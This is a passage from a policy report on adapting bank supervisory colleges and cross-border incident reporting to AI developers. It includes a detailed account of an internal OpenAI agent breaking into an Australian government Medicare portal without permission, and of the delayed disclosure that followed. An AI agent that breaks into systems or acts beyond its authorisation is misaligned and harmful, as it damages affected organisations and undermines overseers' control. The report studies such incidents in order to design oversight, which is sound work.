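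A supervisory college has no powers of its own, so a state gives up no authority by joining. This makes a college fairly easy to start, but it also means the college can do nothing about a problem unless a member is willing to use its own powers. BCCI's college failed because none of its members took responsibility for acting on the warning signs they saw.

### How the home supervisor sets one up

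The Basel Committee gives the home supervisor overall responsibility for a college. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. The home supervisor studies the bank's international operations and designs the college around them, consulting the hosts and the bank where appropriate.
2. It chooses the members and is as open as possible with hosts about its criteria. If a host that it has left out asks why, it should explain. It should also consider other ways to keep that host informed, such as direct contact or a workshop.
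3. It tells the hosts and the bank how the college is organised and who belongs to it.
4. Before each meeting it sends out the agenda, the papers and the list of people attending, early enough for hosts to prepare and choose the right person to send.
5. It records the main points and the agreed actions, and keeps track of any joint work.
6. It coordinates the college's requests to the bank, so that the bank does not have to answer the same question several times.

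Hosts continue to question the bank's local managers directly. If those managers cannot supply the information, the host asks the home supervisor, which should try to help promptly. For the largest banks, the most important members of the college should meet at least once a year, with at least some attending in person.

The home supervisor has a great deal of discretion in setting up the college. A host it excludes has no right to join, but it can expect reasons if it asks.

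The EU has turned much of the procedure into law. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/790* (2025), the home supervisor sends future members a draft map of the banking group and considers their comments. It then invites them to join, and an authority that has not objected by the deadline becomes a member. It may also propose observers whom the law does not require it to invite. Any member can object in writing, with reasons, and the home supervisor invites these observers only when all members agree. It updates the map at least once a year.

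*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025) lists what the members' written arrangements must cover, including secure channels, confidential information and what happens when a member leaves. It also requires members to send people who can commit their authorities to the planned decisions, as far as possible. Both regulations came into force on 28 August 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), a financial regulation blog.

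### One meeting or several

The Basel Committee describes three ways to organise a college. The drawbacks in the table come partly from its guidelines and partly from supervisors' experience.

| Structure | Who meets | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single college | All members together | A bank with a few supervisors, each responsible for a material part of it | Discussion becomes shallower if many more join |
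| Core and universal college | A small core of key supervisors, and a wider group for general information | A large bank with a few main markets and many small ones | The wider group learns less than the core |
| Variable structures | Separate groups for a region, a business line or a type of risk, often with overlapping members | A complex bank whose hosts have different concerns | More meetings to staff, and a risk of fragmenting the work |

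The structure of supervisory colleges varies widely. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015) describes one global bank with a general college of 38 supervisors and no core college. Another had a core college of four hosts and no wider group. A third had four structures, including a core college with six hosts, a global college open to every host and a regional college led by a prominent host. Core colleges in the case studies had between three and ten members.

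A college has a core because members may share less in a larger group. The Basel Committee acknowledges this in its guidelines and asks home supervisors to find a balance. Naqvi made the same point about BCCI's college, although he had his own reasons for keeping it small.

The difficulty is partly legal, because supervisors outside Europe mostly sign confidentiality agreements in pairs. Five supervisors need 10 agreements to cover every pair, while 38 need 703. The rest is a matter of trust, since an official who would speak frankly to four familiar colleagues may say little in a room of 40.

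Out of caution, the home supervisor of one global bank gave its wider college mostly public information, despite confidentiality agreements. Several hosts told it that they learned very little from the meetings. According to the Basel Committee's 2015 report, the home supervisor then began to share more useful material, and trust among the members improved.

Other home supervisors have tried to keep the wider group informed about the core's discussions. One arranged breakfast briefings. Some circulate the core's minutes, though people may write vaguer minutes if they know many others will read them.

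Hosts don't always want a bigger role either. Attending takes time and money, and some hosts told the Committee that they had turned down invitations for that reason.

### Two tests for membership

A home supervisor that has to limit the college's membership can consider how much each host state matters to the bank. The Basel Committee suggests looking at the state's share of the group's risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are). A state can also matter because the bank's activities there could seriously harm the whole group, or because the bank runs a regional hub or a central risk management function there.

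The home supervisor should also consider how much the bank matters to the host state. The Committee mentions the bank's market share there, whether it is an integral part of the financial infrastructure, and whether the host supervisor has classed it as systemically important in that state.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose a bank with assets of €1 trillion holds €5 billion of them in a small country whose banking system has assets of €20 billion. Those holdings are 0.5 per cent of the bank's assets but a quarter of the country's banking system. A home supervisor concerned only with the safety of the group could reasonably ignore the country, but the bank may be the most important one that the country's own supervisor oversees.

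In the Basel Committee's 2015 case studies, many hosts called college membership a critical issue. Home supervisors were increasingly considering a bank's importance to the host, along with factors such as rapid local growth and a large retail business. Several shared their membership criteria with hosts, but the practice was not yet widespread.

The EU sets numerical thresholds for both tests. Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, the map of a banking group records whether a subsidiary holds more than 2 per cent of deposits in its member state, along with other signs of local importance. It also records how important a local operation is to the group if the operation exceeds 1 per cent of the group's total assets and off-balance-sheet items.

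But the EU treats supervisors outside its borders less generously. Within the EU, the supervisor of every subsidiary and the host supervisor of every significant branch are invited to become members. The home supervisor has to offer an outside supervisor observer status only if the local operation passes the 1 per cent test and the country has equivalent confidentiality rules. The small country in the example would fail that test if it were outside the EU, because the test measures the operation's importance to the bank rather than to the country. Its supervisor could still ask to observe, but a single member's objection could hold up the invitation.

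### Joint decisions in the European Union

EU colleges can also set a bank's capital requirements together, which other colleges generally cannot do. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that promotes consistent bank supervision, can settle disagreements.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), as it stood at the end of 2020, sets out the procedure. Suppose a Swedish bank owns a Danish one. On 1 March the Swedish supervisor sends the Danish supervisor a report on the group's risks. They then have until 1 July, four months, to agree how much capital the group and each bank within it must hold. There are three possible outcomes:

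- They agree. The Swedish supervisor gives the parent bank a document with full reasons, both supervisors apply the decision, and they update it every year.
- They fail to agree, and neither has referred the matter to the EBA by 1 July. The Swedish supervisor sets the requirement for the group and the Danish supervisor sets it for the Danish bank, after each has considered the other's views.
- One of them refers the dispute to the EBA before the deadline. Both must then wait. The EBA has one month to decide, and both must follow its decision.

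The same procedure covers significant findings about liquidity. In both cases, the Danish supervisor makes the final decision about the Danish bank unless someone refers the matter to the EBA. The deadline probably matters as much as the EBA's power, because it forces both supervisors to state a figure and defend it.

Joint decisions work between Sweden and Denmark because they share the same banking law and accept the same body to settle their disputes. The Basel Committee concluded in 2015 that joint decisions on capital and liquidity were probably unrealistic for countries without a common legal framework. Some supervisors from outside the EU contribute to the risk assessment of a European banking group, but they do not sign the decision.

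For AI models, the EU has less need for joint decisions among its members, because the AI Office already acts for all 27. Joint decisions between the EU, the United States and Britain would require common rules and a body that all three accepted to settle disputes, and they have neither.

### What reviews of colleges have found

Most of the evidence on colleges comes from the supervisors who run and attend them. For its 2015 report, the Basel Committee heard 13 case studies from supervisors in the Americas, Europe and Asia. It also collected data on 68 banking groups and found that all but two global systemically important banks had a college. Those two had very limited international operations.

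Both home and host supervisors thought colleges had improved, and disputes over membership seemed less pronounced. But some authorities sent people too junior to agree on any follow-up, and others sent people too senior to know the details of the bank. Some hosts stayed quiet while the bank's managers were in the room and raised significant problems with the home supervisor afterwards. Hosts blamed late papers and shallow presentations, and a few banks still showed supervisors material they had prepared for investors.

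Some home supervisors found ways to get more out of college meetings. One sent the core members questions about the bank's internal audit in their countries, had the chief auditor answer questions at the meeting, and circulated a revised set of questions for the next meeting. Another passed the members' concerns to the bank, expected it to correct the problems, and required a written report on how it had done so.

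The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) used surveys. Supervisors reported that members were sharing more information, but home supervisors were more enthusiastic than hosts. Hosts wanted to know more about how home supervisors chose members, and were unsure how much their contributions influenced the assessment of the group's risks. Both sides were short of staff, and they often disagreed about what a college should provide.

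The EBA (2026) followed six colleges closely in 2025 and attended nine of their meetings. It judged cooperation to be good overall, but the home supervisor sometimes supplied most of the information, and in some colleges it also raised most of the challenges. Papers sometimes arrived shortly before meetings, which hosts had complained about ten years earlier. Members still tended to discuss the bank one subsidiary at a time, although a college is meant to look at the whole group. Some colleges settled parts of their joint decisions mainly in writing, with little discussion of the proposed figures. The EBA chose these colleges partly because it saw room for improvement in them, so the average college may do better.

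The EU also has separate colleges for anti-money-laundering supervisors. The EBA (2025) found that these colleges had made supervision more effective by helping authorities exchange information. However, they had not yet achieved one of their key aims, coordinating their response to problems that affected several parts of a group.

None of these reviews measured whether colleges make banks safer, and the 2015 case studies were not meant to judge individual colleges. The Basel Committee listed Credit Suisse among the banks with colleges in both 2015 and 2017, and the bank collapsed in 2023. The evidence suggests that colleges help supervisors understand a bank, but that getting supervisors to act together is much harder.

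### A college for an imaginary AI developer

Some writers on AI have borrowed other parts of bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on the idea of a supervisor based inside the bank, and Mehta draws on the buffers, stress tests and coordinated responses that regulators introduced after 2008. The college described below is an extrapolation from the Basel guidelines, not a published proposal, and its figures are invented.

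A developer has its headquarters in State A and does all its training there. It earns 20 per cent of its revenue in State B, 3 per cent in State D and 2 per cent in State C. The health service in C depends on its model to read scans and sort urgent cases, while D has no critical use for it. State F supplies almost no revenue, but a data centre there holds a copy of the weights. The remaining revenue comes from A and from many small markets. We assume that A has a competent supervisor with legal powers over the company.

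| State | How much the state matters to the developer | How much the developer matters to the state | Place in the college |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Headquarters and all training | Home of the company | Runs the college |
| B | High: 20% of revenue | Probably high, because of wide commercial use | Core |
| C | Low: 2% of revenue | Very high: the health service depends on the model | Core |
| D | Low: 3% of revenue | Low: no critical use | Wider group |
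| F | High: a theft of the weights there would affect the whole company | Low | Core, mainly for security |

B would clearly qualify for a seat because it accounts for a fifth of the company's revenue, even if its businesses could switch to another model immediately.

If A considered only what matters to the company, measured by revenue, a cut-off of 5 per cent would admit only B. A cut-off of 3 per cent would also admit D, which has little at stake, but still exclude C. A cut-off of 2 per cent would admit both C and D. No revenue cut-off would admit F. A can admit C without D only if it also considers what would happen to C's hospitals if the model failed or disappeared.

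There is a good reason to put C in the core college. If A orders the developer to withdraw or change the model, C's hospitals need to know beforehand, and a general briefing some weeks later would be useless to them. A bank supervisor might still put C in the wider group, because core colleges in banking typically consist of the hosts where the bank has its most significant operations, while a bank's importance to the host tends to count more towards membership of the wider group. With C included, the core would have only four members, A, B, C and F.

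This would not work if a dozen countries depended on the model in the same way, because the core would be as unwieldy as a universal college. A separate group for countries with critical uses, one of the variable structures in the Basel guidelines, would serve them better.

A also needs a way to find out whether C depends on the model. The developer may not know, because a hospital can use the model through a cloud company. C should therefore supply the evidence, including which hospitals use the model, for which tasks, how long they could manage without it and whether they have tested a substitute. C has some reason to exaggerate its dependence, since core members receive more information, but A can check most of these answers.

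F would not qualify on revenue, but revenue is a poor measure of what matters to this company. The Basel guidelines also count activities that pose a material risk to the whole bank, and the data centre in F easily meets that description. F needs to take part when the college discusses how the company protects its weights, but it does not need the test results of unreleased models. The EU's rules for banks let the home supervisor invite observers for only the agenda items relevant to their work, and A could treat F in the same way. If A does not trust F's government to leave the weights alone, it should tell the developer to move them, because excluding F from the college would not make them any safer.

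A should tell D why D is not in the core. D would receive a briefing after each core meeting and could submit questions beforehand. The small markets could get a regular newsletter, which some bank supervisors already use. D's position could also change much faster than a bank's host would expect, since a tax office or a power grid operator could start to rely on the model within months. An annual review of the membership, as in the EU's rules for banks, would be too slow, so D should be able to ask for a new assessment whenever it adopts a critical use.

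### If the home state will not convene it

All of this depends on A, and not every home state will be as capable or as willing. Host states could start a college without the home state. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's regional college for HSBC's main subsidiary there is a partial precedent, but it exists alongside a wider college led by Britain, HSBC's home supervisor. The AI Office could perhaps convene the hosts of an American developer in a similar way to compare incidents and the answers the company gave each of them. Still, no member would have authority over training or internal deployment, and BCCI's history suggests that each might wait for another to act.

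The developer could also agree by contract to cooperate with a college before any law required it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the New York clearing house examined its member banks by agreement before the United States had a central bank. It published its findings and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Examining banks later became a statutory function. The precedent is encouraging, but expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to do business. A group of supervisors without legal powers would have no comparable threat against a developer that stopped responding.

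### The first year

With A in charge, the first year might look like this.

| Month | Work | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A maps the developer's offices, data centres, copies of the weights and critical users, and asks hosts to correct the draft | A and all known hosts |
| 3 | A sends invitations with its membership criteria. Members agree on how to treat confidential material and exchange contact details, including numbers for nights and weekends | Core and wider group |
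| 4 | Hosts send A their questions, and A combines them into one request to the developer | Core and wider group |
| 5 | A circulates the developer's answers and the papers for the first meeting, four weeks ahead | Core |
| 6 | The core meets in person for two days. A briefs the wider group the next morning | Core, then wider group |
| 7 | A sends the developer the core's agreed concerns, with a date for a written reply | A |
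| 7–10 | Each host studies what would happen locally if the model were unavailable for a week | B, C and D |
| 9 | A video call covers the developer's reply and any model it plans to release | Core |
| 11 | Members rehearse their response to a theft of the weights from the data centre in F | Core |
| 12 | A collects feedback, reviews the membership and compares supervisory plans for the next year | Core and wider group |

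The core's two days in month 6 could follow this agenda:

- **Main concerns.** Each supervisor names the risks that worry it most. The group compares them with the risks that the developer itself ranks highest, a question that the Basel Committee suggests for banks.
- **Security and internal deployment.** A reports what it has found at head office. F reports on its inspection of the data centre.
- **Dependence on the model.** C explains how its hospitals use the model and how much notice they need before it changes.
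- **Questions to the developer.** Senior managers join for half a day to discuss their release plans and recent incidents. Supervisors also ask whether staff bonuses reward fast releases over careful ones. The Basel Committee's 2017 report lists pay as a possible topic for bank colleges, although it found that their members did not widely share information about it.
- **Follow-up.** The managers leave, and the supervisors agree on what A will tell the company, who will check each point and by when.

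The company's managers join for the middle of the meeting, as some host supervisors have suggested for bank colleges. This lets members agree on their questions beforehand and compare impressions afterwards. B and C should each ask the managers at least one question themselves, since hosts in bank colleges too often leave this to the home supervisor.

The joint study of a week without the model deliberately avoids using the weights or secret test results, so members can finish it before they trust each other with more sensitive material. It would also give A better evidence for the membership review in month 12. If D discovered through the study that its emergency call centres had begun to use the model, A would have good reason to move D into the core.

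A shortage of staff could limit all of this. Officials from B and C would probably have to attend a similar college for every major developer, and even the AI Office has few people to send. Holding several colleges in the same city in the same week would reduce travel. Merging them would save more time, but no developer would speak openly about its unreleased models in front of a competitor.

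## Sharing information and reporting incidents across borders

A supervisory college gives its members a place to share information, but it cannot make them share bad news. Bank supervisors have detailed guidance on what to tell each other, yet they still have reasons to withhold information when a bank is in trouble. Supervisors of AI developers have no such guidance yet. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company did not tell the agency responsible until September.

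### What bank supervisors tell each other

Supervisors need some information before they license a foreign office, some at regular intervals, and some only in a crisis. The Basel Committee describes four routes for this information in its guidance on home and host supervision. The foreign office reports to head office and to the host supervisor, head office reports to the home supervisor, and the host supervisor reports to the home supervisor. The home supervisor can therefore compare what head office says about a Singapore branch with what the Singaporean authorities report.

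The guidance also lists six ways for the home supervisor to inspect a bank's foreign office, ranging from a visit by the supervisor's own examiners to a report by the bank's internal auditors. If files contain confidential customer information, the host supervisor can examine them and then evaluate the results jointly with the home supervisor.

Colleges also exchange more general material. The left column of the table lists some of the Basel Committee's examples, and the right column lists inferred equivalents for an AI developer.

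| Shared in a bank's college | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Assessments of the bank's main risks | The home supervisor's view of the main dangers from the developer's models |
| Stress-test results | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities and of attempts to defeat safeguards |
| Capital and liquidity plans | Plans for training, internal deployment and release |
| Highlights of internal and external audits | Findings of security audits and embedded evaluators |
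| Actions against the bank that may affect its operations | Orders to delay, change or withdraw a model |
| Supervisory plans and crisis contacts | The same |

The home supervisor also owes each host three kinds of information:

- **News about the local office.** If the home supervisor learns from head office of a problem abroad, it consults the host early, and the host reports back on what it finds.
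- **Its own methods.** The host needs to know how the home supervisor oversees the bank and what rules it applies, so that it can judge how far to rely on that work.
- **Serious problems in the group.** The host should hear about any significant problem at head office or elsewhere in the bank, especially if the local office is important in the host's market.

A home supervisor that doubts the integrity of a local office, the quality of its managers or the parent's internal controls should tell the host immediately. But the more general duty to report problems in the group applies only "to the extent possible". For AI, the general duty matters most, because hosts cannot see what happens at a developer's head office.

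### Three conditions for confidential material

A supervisor usually needs legal permission to pass on what a bank has told it in confidence. Supervisors call such a permission an information gateway. They create most gateways through memorandums of understanding between two authorities, and they can add others by amending a memorandum or signing a confidentiality agreement for one college. The Basel Committee sets three conditions for these arrangements:

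- **Materiality.** The two countries have enough cross-border banking business to justify an agreement, or expect to have it.
- **Equivalent confidentiality.** The receiving country's law protects the information as well as the sender's law does.
- **Reliability.** The receiving authority can protect and share information in practice. The sender considers its record as a regulator and the credibility of the country's courts and politics.

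A sender has to check both the recipient country's secrecy law (equivalence) and whether its authorities keep information confidential in practice (reliability). A country with a strong law may still have a ministry that leaks often.

Equivalence and reliability would need few changes to apply to AI, but materiality would need more. The agency that owned the Australian website had not hired anyone to send an agent there. OpenAI was running the agent for its own training and evaluation, and the agent could have reached a country where the company had no customers. For incidents, a better test of materiality would be whether the developer's model affected people or computer systems in the country.

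The agreements are usually statements of intent. They specify which information officials may share and with whom, but officials may still be unwilling to share it.

### Why supervisors withhold bad news

*Cooperation in International Banking Supervision* (Holthausen and Rønde, 2004) models the closure of a bank that operates in two countries. Each supervisor wants the best outcome for its own country, and one has to rely on reports from the other that it cannot verify, which economists call cheap talk. Unless the two countries' interests coincide perfectly, the supervisors cannot achieve the closure decisions that would be best for the countries together, though the result improves as their interests come closer. The bank can also choose where to invest to escape closure.

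An example with invented numbers shows why a home supervisor might not report honestly. Suppose a developer's problems are rated from 0 to 10, with every level equally likely. The home supervisor wants the host to act only from 7 upwards, while the host wants to act from 4. If the home supervisor honestly reported a 5, the host would restrict the company, so the home supervisor calls everything below 7 "minor". The host knows this, but it does nothing about "minor" problems because they average 3.5, which is below its threshold. It therefore misses every problem between 4 and 7, which is 30 per cent of all cases.

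If the host wanted to act on any problem rated 3 or higher, it would restrict the company whatever the home supervisor said, because problems reported as "minor" would still average 3.5.

Katia D'Hulster's *Cross-Border Banking Supervision*, a 2011 World Bank study, examines conflicts of incentive between home and host supervisors. These conflicts can make a legally sound agreement fail. While a bank is healthy, the home supervisor has almost nothing to lose by sharing a report on it. When the bank weakens, a host that learns of the trouble may keep the bank's cash within its borders, which makes the home supervisor's problem worse. A host can have a similar reason to stay silent if it fears that head office will close the local business. Supervisors do sometimes withhold information that a foreign colleague needs, as the Bank of England did when it decided to keep information about BCCI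 from the Federal Reserve.

A numerical example shows the same conflict. Suppose a home supervisor learns that a developer's model has a serious flaw. If it tells the host, the host will restrict the developer, and the home state will lose 10. If it stays silent, the expected harm is 20, of which the home state bears 2 and the host 18. For simplicity, assume that a warning prevents all the harm and that the host loses nothing from the restriction.

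| Home supervisor's choice | Cost to home state | Cost to host state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stay silent | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Disclosure makes the two states better off by 10 in total, but the home state is better off by 8 if it stays silent. It will therefore say nothing if the two supervisors deal with each other only once.

The home and host states will usually deal with each other again, and a host that discovers the home state's silence may stop cooperating. Let V be the value of future cooperation to the home state, and p the chance that the host discovers the silence and ends cooperation. The home state does better to report once p × V is more than 8. If cooperation is worth 20, the chance of discovery has to exceed 40 per cent. If it is worth only 7, the home state does better to stay silent even when discovery is certain.

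The host can also give the home state less reason to stay silent. If the host promised a narrower restriction that still prevented the harm, and the home state lost 5 from it instead of 10, the home state would gain only 3 by staying silent. With cooperation worth 20, silence would then stop being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed 15 per cent. A host that responds to every warning with its harshest measure will probably get fewer warnings.

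These numbers are less encouraging for AI than for banking. A large home state may need little from a small host, which would make V low. The chance of discovery may also be low, as the Australian case suggests.

### The Medicare portal

An agency called Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service was a public website with figures on health spending and drug subsidies. On 23 November 2026 the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from them. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) adds OpenAI's meetings with Australian officials and its publications that month.

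| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 am | An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of public models, is researching medical spending. It fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then breaks into the Medicare portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. |
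| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, apparently without mentioning the breach. |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox. |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the vulnerability is real. An OpenAI vice-president meets senior officials and apparently does not raise it. |
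| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability. |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for reporting misbehaving models, along with several incidents. It leaves out the Australian one. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a first technical briefing. |
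| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public from New York. |

Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

The delay had several causes. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The report then took about nine days to get from an Australian government inbox to the prime minister's office. Most of the public anger was about the 29 days, but an earlier email would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

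OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned to report even partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The wish to investigate first is believable, since the June logs were enormous, but it does not explain why the email went to a public inbox or why nobody mentioned the breach at a meeting four days later. Perhaps the executives who met Australian officials had not heard of it, which would be a failure of internal communication.

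Hashim also criticises OpenAI for omitting the case from its publications on 16 September. That omission is easier to defend than the company's silence towards officials, because the agency had confirmed the vulnerability only the day before and announcing it might have helped other attackers. The released messages show that government staff also worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. The company should have told officials in August and the public after the repair.

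### What the agent reached

OpenAI and the government agree that there is no evidence the agent reached patients' records or other personal information, and that it had no permission to do what it did. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology dated 28 September, accepts that the company's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

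Accounts differed over whether the agent had only read data or had also written some. Albanese said it had written files to an internal server, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), published the day he spoke. Investigators were still examining that claim, and OpenAI's public account mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names.

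But OpenAI had already told the agency more in its email of 10 September, which ABC News later obtained. It said the model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. The model had used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file and read it back. So the company had privately acknowledged that the model wrote to the server. The email does not make clear whether the model wrote anything else.

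Australian officials could not easily have discovered the breach on their own. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said that until the briefing on 22 September, the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing. Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. In the worked example's terms, p would have been close to zero.

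Outsiders can sometimes report an incident. Hashim reports that researchers at Transluce, an AI safety organisation, found signs that other OpenAI agents had been trying to hack websites from March until mid-September. A host country that searched its own servers for similar signs would depend less on the company's honesty.

### Whether the United States knew

Published accounts do not say whether any US authority knew of the breach before Australia did. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its models had also accessed public data on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and data from the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). The disclosure shows that the company was reviewing incidents involving American agencies, but not when it told those agencies or whether it mentioned Australia.

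American officials may well not have known, because as of July neither of the two federal bodies best placed to receive incident reports could require them. If any did know, no published arrangement obliged them to warn the Australian government. A bank's home supervisor would have had a duty in a similar situation to tell the host supervisor about a serious problem in the group. OpenAI contacted the affected agency directly, and decided for itself when to do so, whom to tell and what to say.

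### Australia's response

The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. It set up a taskforce and a review of AI-related cyber incidents, and began to consider whether anyone had committed a crime (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). Officials were also going to investigate why the country's security agencies had missed the breach.

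The crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the health department of Victoria also turned out to be involved, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). OpenAI had not considered the attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare serious enough to disclose, because the agent's activity there "seemed consistent with public access".

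By October the government was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome it. The breach has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law could require developers to report incidents to Australian authorities, but every other host country would need its own law. A developer with an incident in 20 countries might then face 20 forms and deadlines. A college could avoid this by agreeing on one reporting rule for all its members.

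### A rule a college could adopt

The rule below is this report's own draft, based on the banking guidance and the failures in the Australian case. Its time periods are judgments, and a college could reasonably choose others.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The developer has reasonable grounds to believe that one of its models, released or not, entered or altered someone else's computer system without permission, or escaped from a test environment, or that an outsider obtained model weights. The sensitivity of the data does not matter. The developer lists failed attempts in a monthly report. |
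| **Deadline** | A first notice within 24 hours, even if most facts are missing. An update within 72 hours of the first notice, then one every week until the case closes. A full report within 30 days. |
| **Recipient** | The home supervisor and the supervisor of every affected state, at the same time, through a secure channel and a telephone number that someone answers day and night. The developer also tells the affected organisation. It keeps trying until each recipient confirms that it has the notice. |
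| **Minimum content** | What happened and when; which systems the model reached; what it read, copied, changed or created; whether it could still have access; which model it was and which safeguards were off; what the developer has done; what it does not yet know; and a named engineer to call. Technical details of the weakness go only to the affected state and organisation until they have repaired it. |

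Under this rule, OpenAI would have notified Australia by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. The message would have reached an official on duty instead of waiting almost 36 hours in an inbox.

The 24 hours run from the moment the developer has reasonable grounds for belief, so a company that never looks at its logs would never have to report. The rule therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents while they run. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff at once. Searching old records is much more expensive. In late September OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, which few smaller developers could afford.

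Notifying both supervisors at once addresses the home supervisor's incentive to withhold a report. If only the home supervisor received the report, it could face the choice in the worked example and decide to say nothing. The home supervisor still checks the developer's account at head office, tells the other members of the college, and finds out whether the same fault could affect them. If the affected state is not a member of the college, the notice can go to that state's national cyber security agency.

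A broad trigger will produce many reports, because an agent trying an unusual web address is sometimes hard to tell from one attempting a break-in, and with billions of runs even rare events happen often. Putting failed attempts in a monthly list keeps them from overwhelming the duty officers and still lets supervisors see a pattern that the developer has dismissed, such as an agent that fails at one health agency and then succeeds at another.

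Developers may also fear that an early report will be used as evidence against them. Australia's inquiry into possible criminal charges followed OpenAI's own disclosure. A host could promise to treat a prompt and honest notice as a reason for leniency, and a late one as a separate offence. Full immunity would go too far, because it would give developers less reason to prevent break-ins.

A college has no powers of its own, so the duty would have to come from a law in the home or host states, or from a contract with the developer. OpenAI's voluntary framework already favours disclosure when the importance of an incident is uncertain. But it governs what the company publishes and gives foreign governments no right to a private warning.

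### Trade secrets

A developer may object that a report on how its agent escaped would reveal how it trains and tests its models. Bank supervisors handle similar worries by limiting what they ask for and how they use it. The Basel Committee expects a supervisor to be ready to explain why it needs the information. When a home supervisor inspects a foreign office, the host can ask it to use what it learns only for specific supervisory purposes and, as far as the law allows, not to pass it to third parties without consent.

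These limits would work for most first notices, which need no weights, code or training methods. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described the intrusion in a few sentences without any of them. A full report is harder, because supervisors may need such details to understand why the model behaved as it did. A training method could also help a competitor for much longer than details of a bank's trading position, which may lose their value within weeks. The home supervisor could invite a host's experts to its offices to read the most sensitive parts and let them take away only their conclusions.

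### National security

Banking guidance allows for legal limits on what supervisors share. Bank supervisors can usually do their work without state secrets, but AI supervisors often could not. The US process for measuring models' cyber capabilities is classified, so a report that an American model had found a new way into foreign systems might become classified too. The host country would then be less likely to hear about the incidents most dangerous to it than about other incidents.

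A home state can reduce this problem by separating the warning from the evidence. The United States can tell Australia that a model entered a particular server at a particular time without explaining how American officials measure the model's abilities. Banking has a rough precedent for being open about such limits. If a home supervisor finds a serious crime during an inspection abroad and must by law report it to the police at home, it should tell the host before doing so.

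The host also has a security worry, because an incident report may describe an unpatched vulnerability in a government network, and the home supervisor's government may have an intelligence service that would like to exploit it. The National Security Agency's role in the US testing scheme makes this more than a theoretical risk. The draft rule therefore sends the technical details only to the affected state at first. The home supervisor initially learns less about what the model can do, but it can get the details once the host has fixed the vulnerability.

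### Leaks

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each authority independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a developer's secrets in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with five authorities and about 33 per cent with 20.

Bank colleges protect shared information with secure websites, confidentiality agreements and smaller core groups, and they can exclude an authority that fails the test of reliability. These measures reduce ordinary leaks, and a bank can often recover from an embarrassing disclosure. But nobody can recall stolen model weights or instructions for defeating a safeguard once they are circulating. A college overseeing an AI developer should therefore keep the weights out of its files and give detailed security findings only to members that need them.

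Lawful publication needs separate rules. The Australian documents became public because a senator asked for them, and they showed Australians that their own government had also been slow. An agreement that prevented such releases would shield officials from scrutiny as well as protect secrets. Members could agree beforehand that timelines and correspondence may be published after the repair, while technical details of the attack stay confidential.

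A host should receive a first notice even if it has a poor record of keeping secrets. It may have to do without the full report, but it still needs to know that a foreign company's agent has broken into its systems.

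## Reviewing models jointly and relying on another state's review

If 20 host states each wanted to test a new model before it went on sale, the developer would have to give 20 teams access, and they would repeat much of each other's work. Bank supervisors had a similar problem with the statistical models banks use to calculate their own capital needs, because one model can need approval in several countries. Their solution is to have one supervisor lead the review and the others rely on it as far as they can. AI institutes have tested models together since 2024, mainly to compare methods, and their results give some idea of how far one state could rely on another's review.

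### One bank model, several approvals

The riskier a bank's loans, the more capital it needs. Under the standard international rules, a bank needs at least €80 million of capital for €1 billion of ordinary company loans. A bank with permission to use an internal model can use its own records to estimate how many borrowers will default and how much it will lose on each. If the loans are half as risky under the model as under the standard rules, the bank needs only €40 million. Because the bank gains from an optimistic model, supervisors examine the model before the bank may use it.

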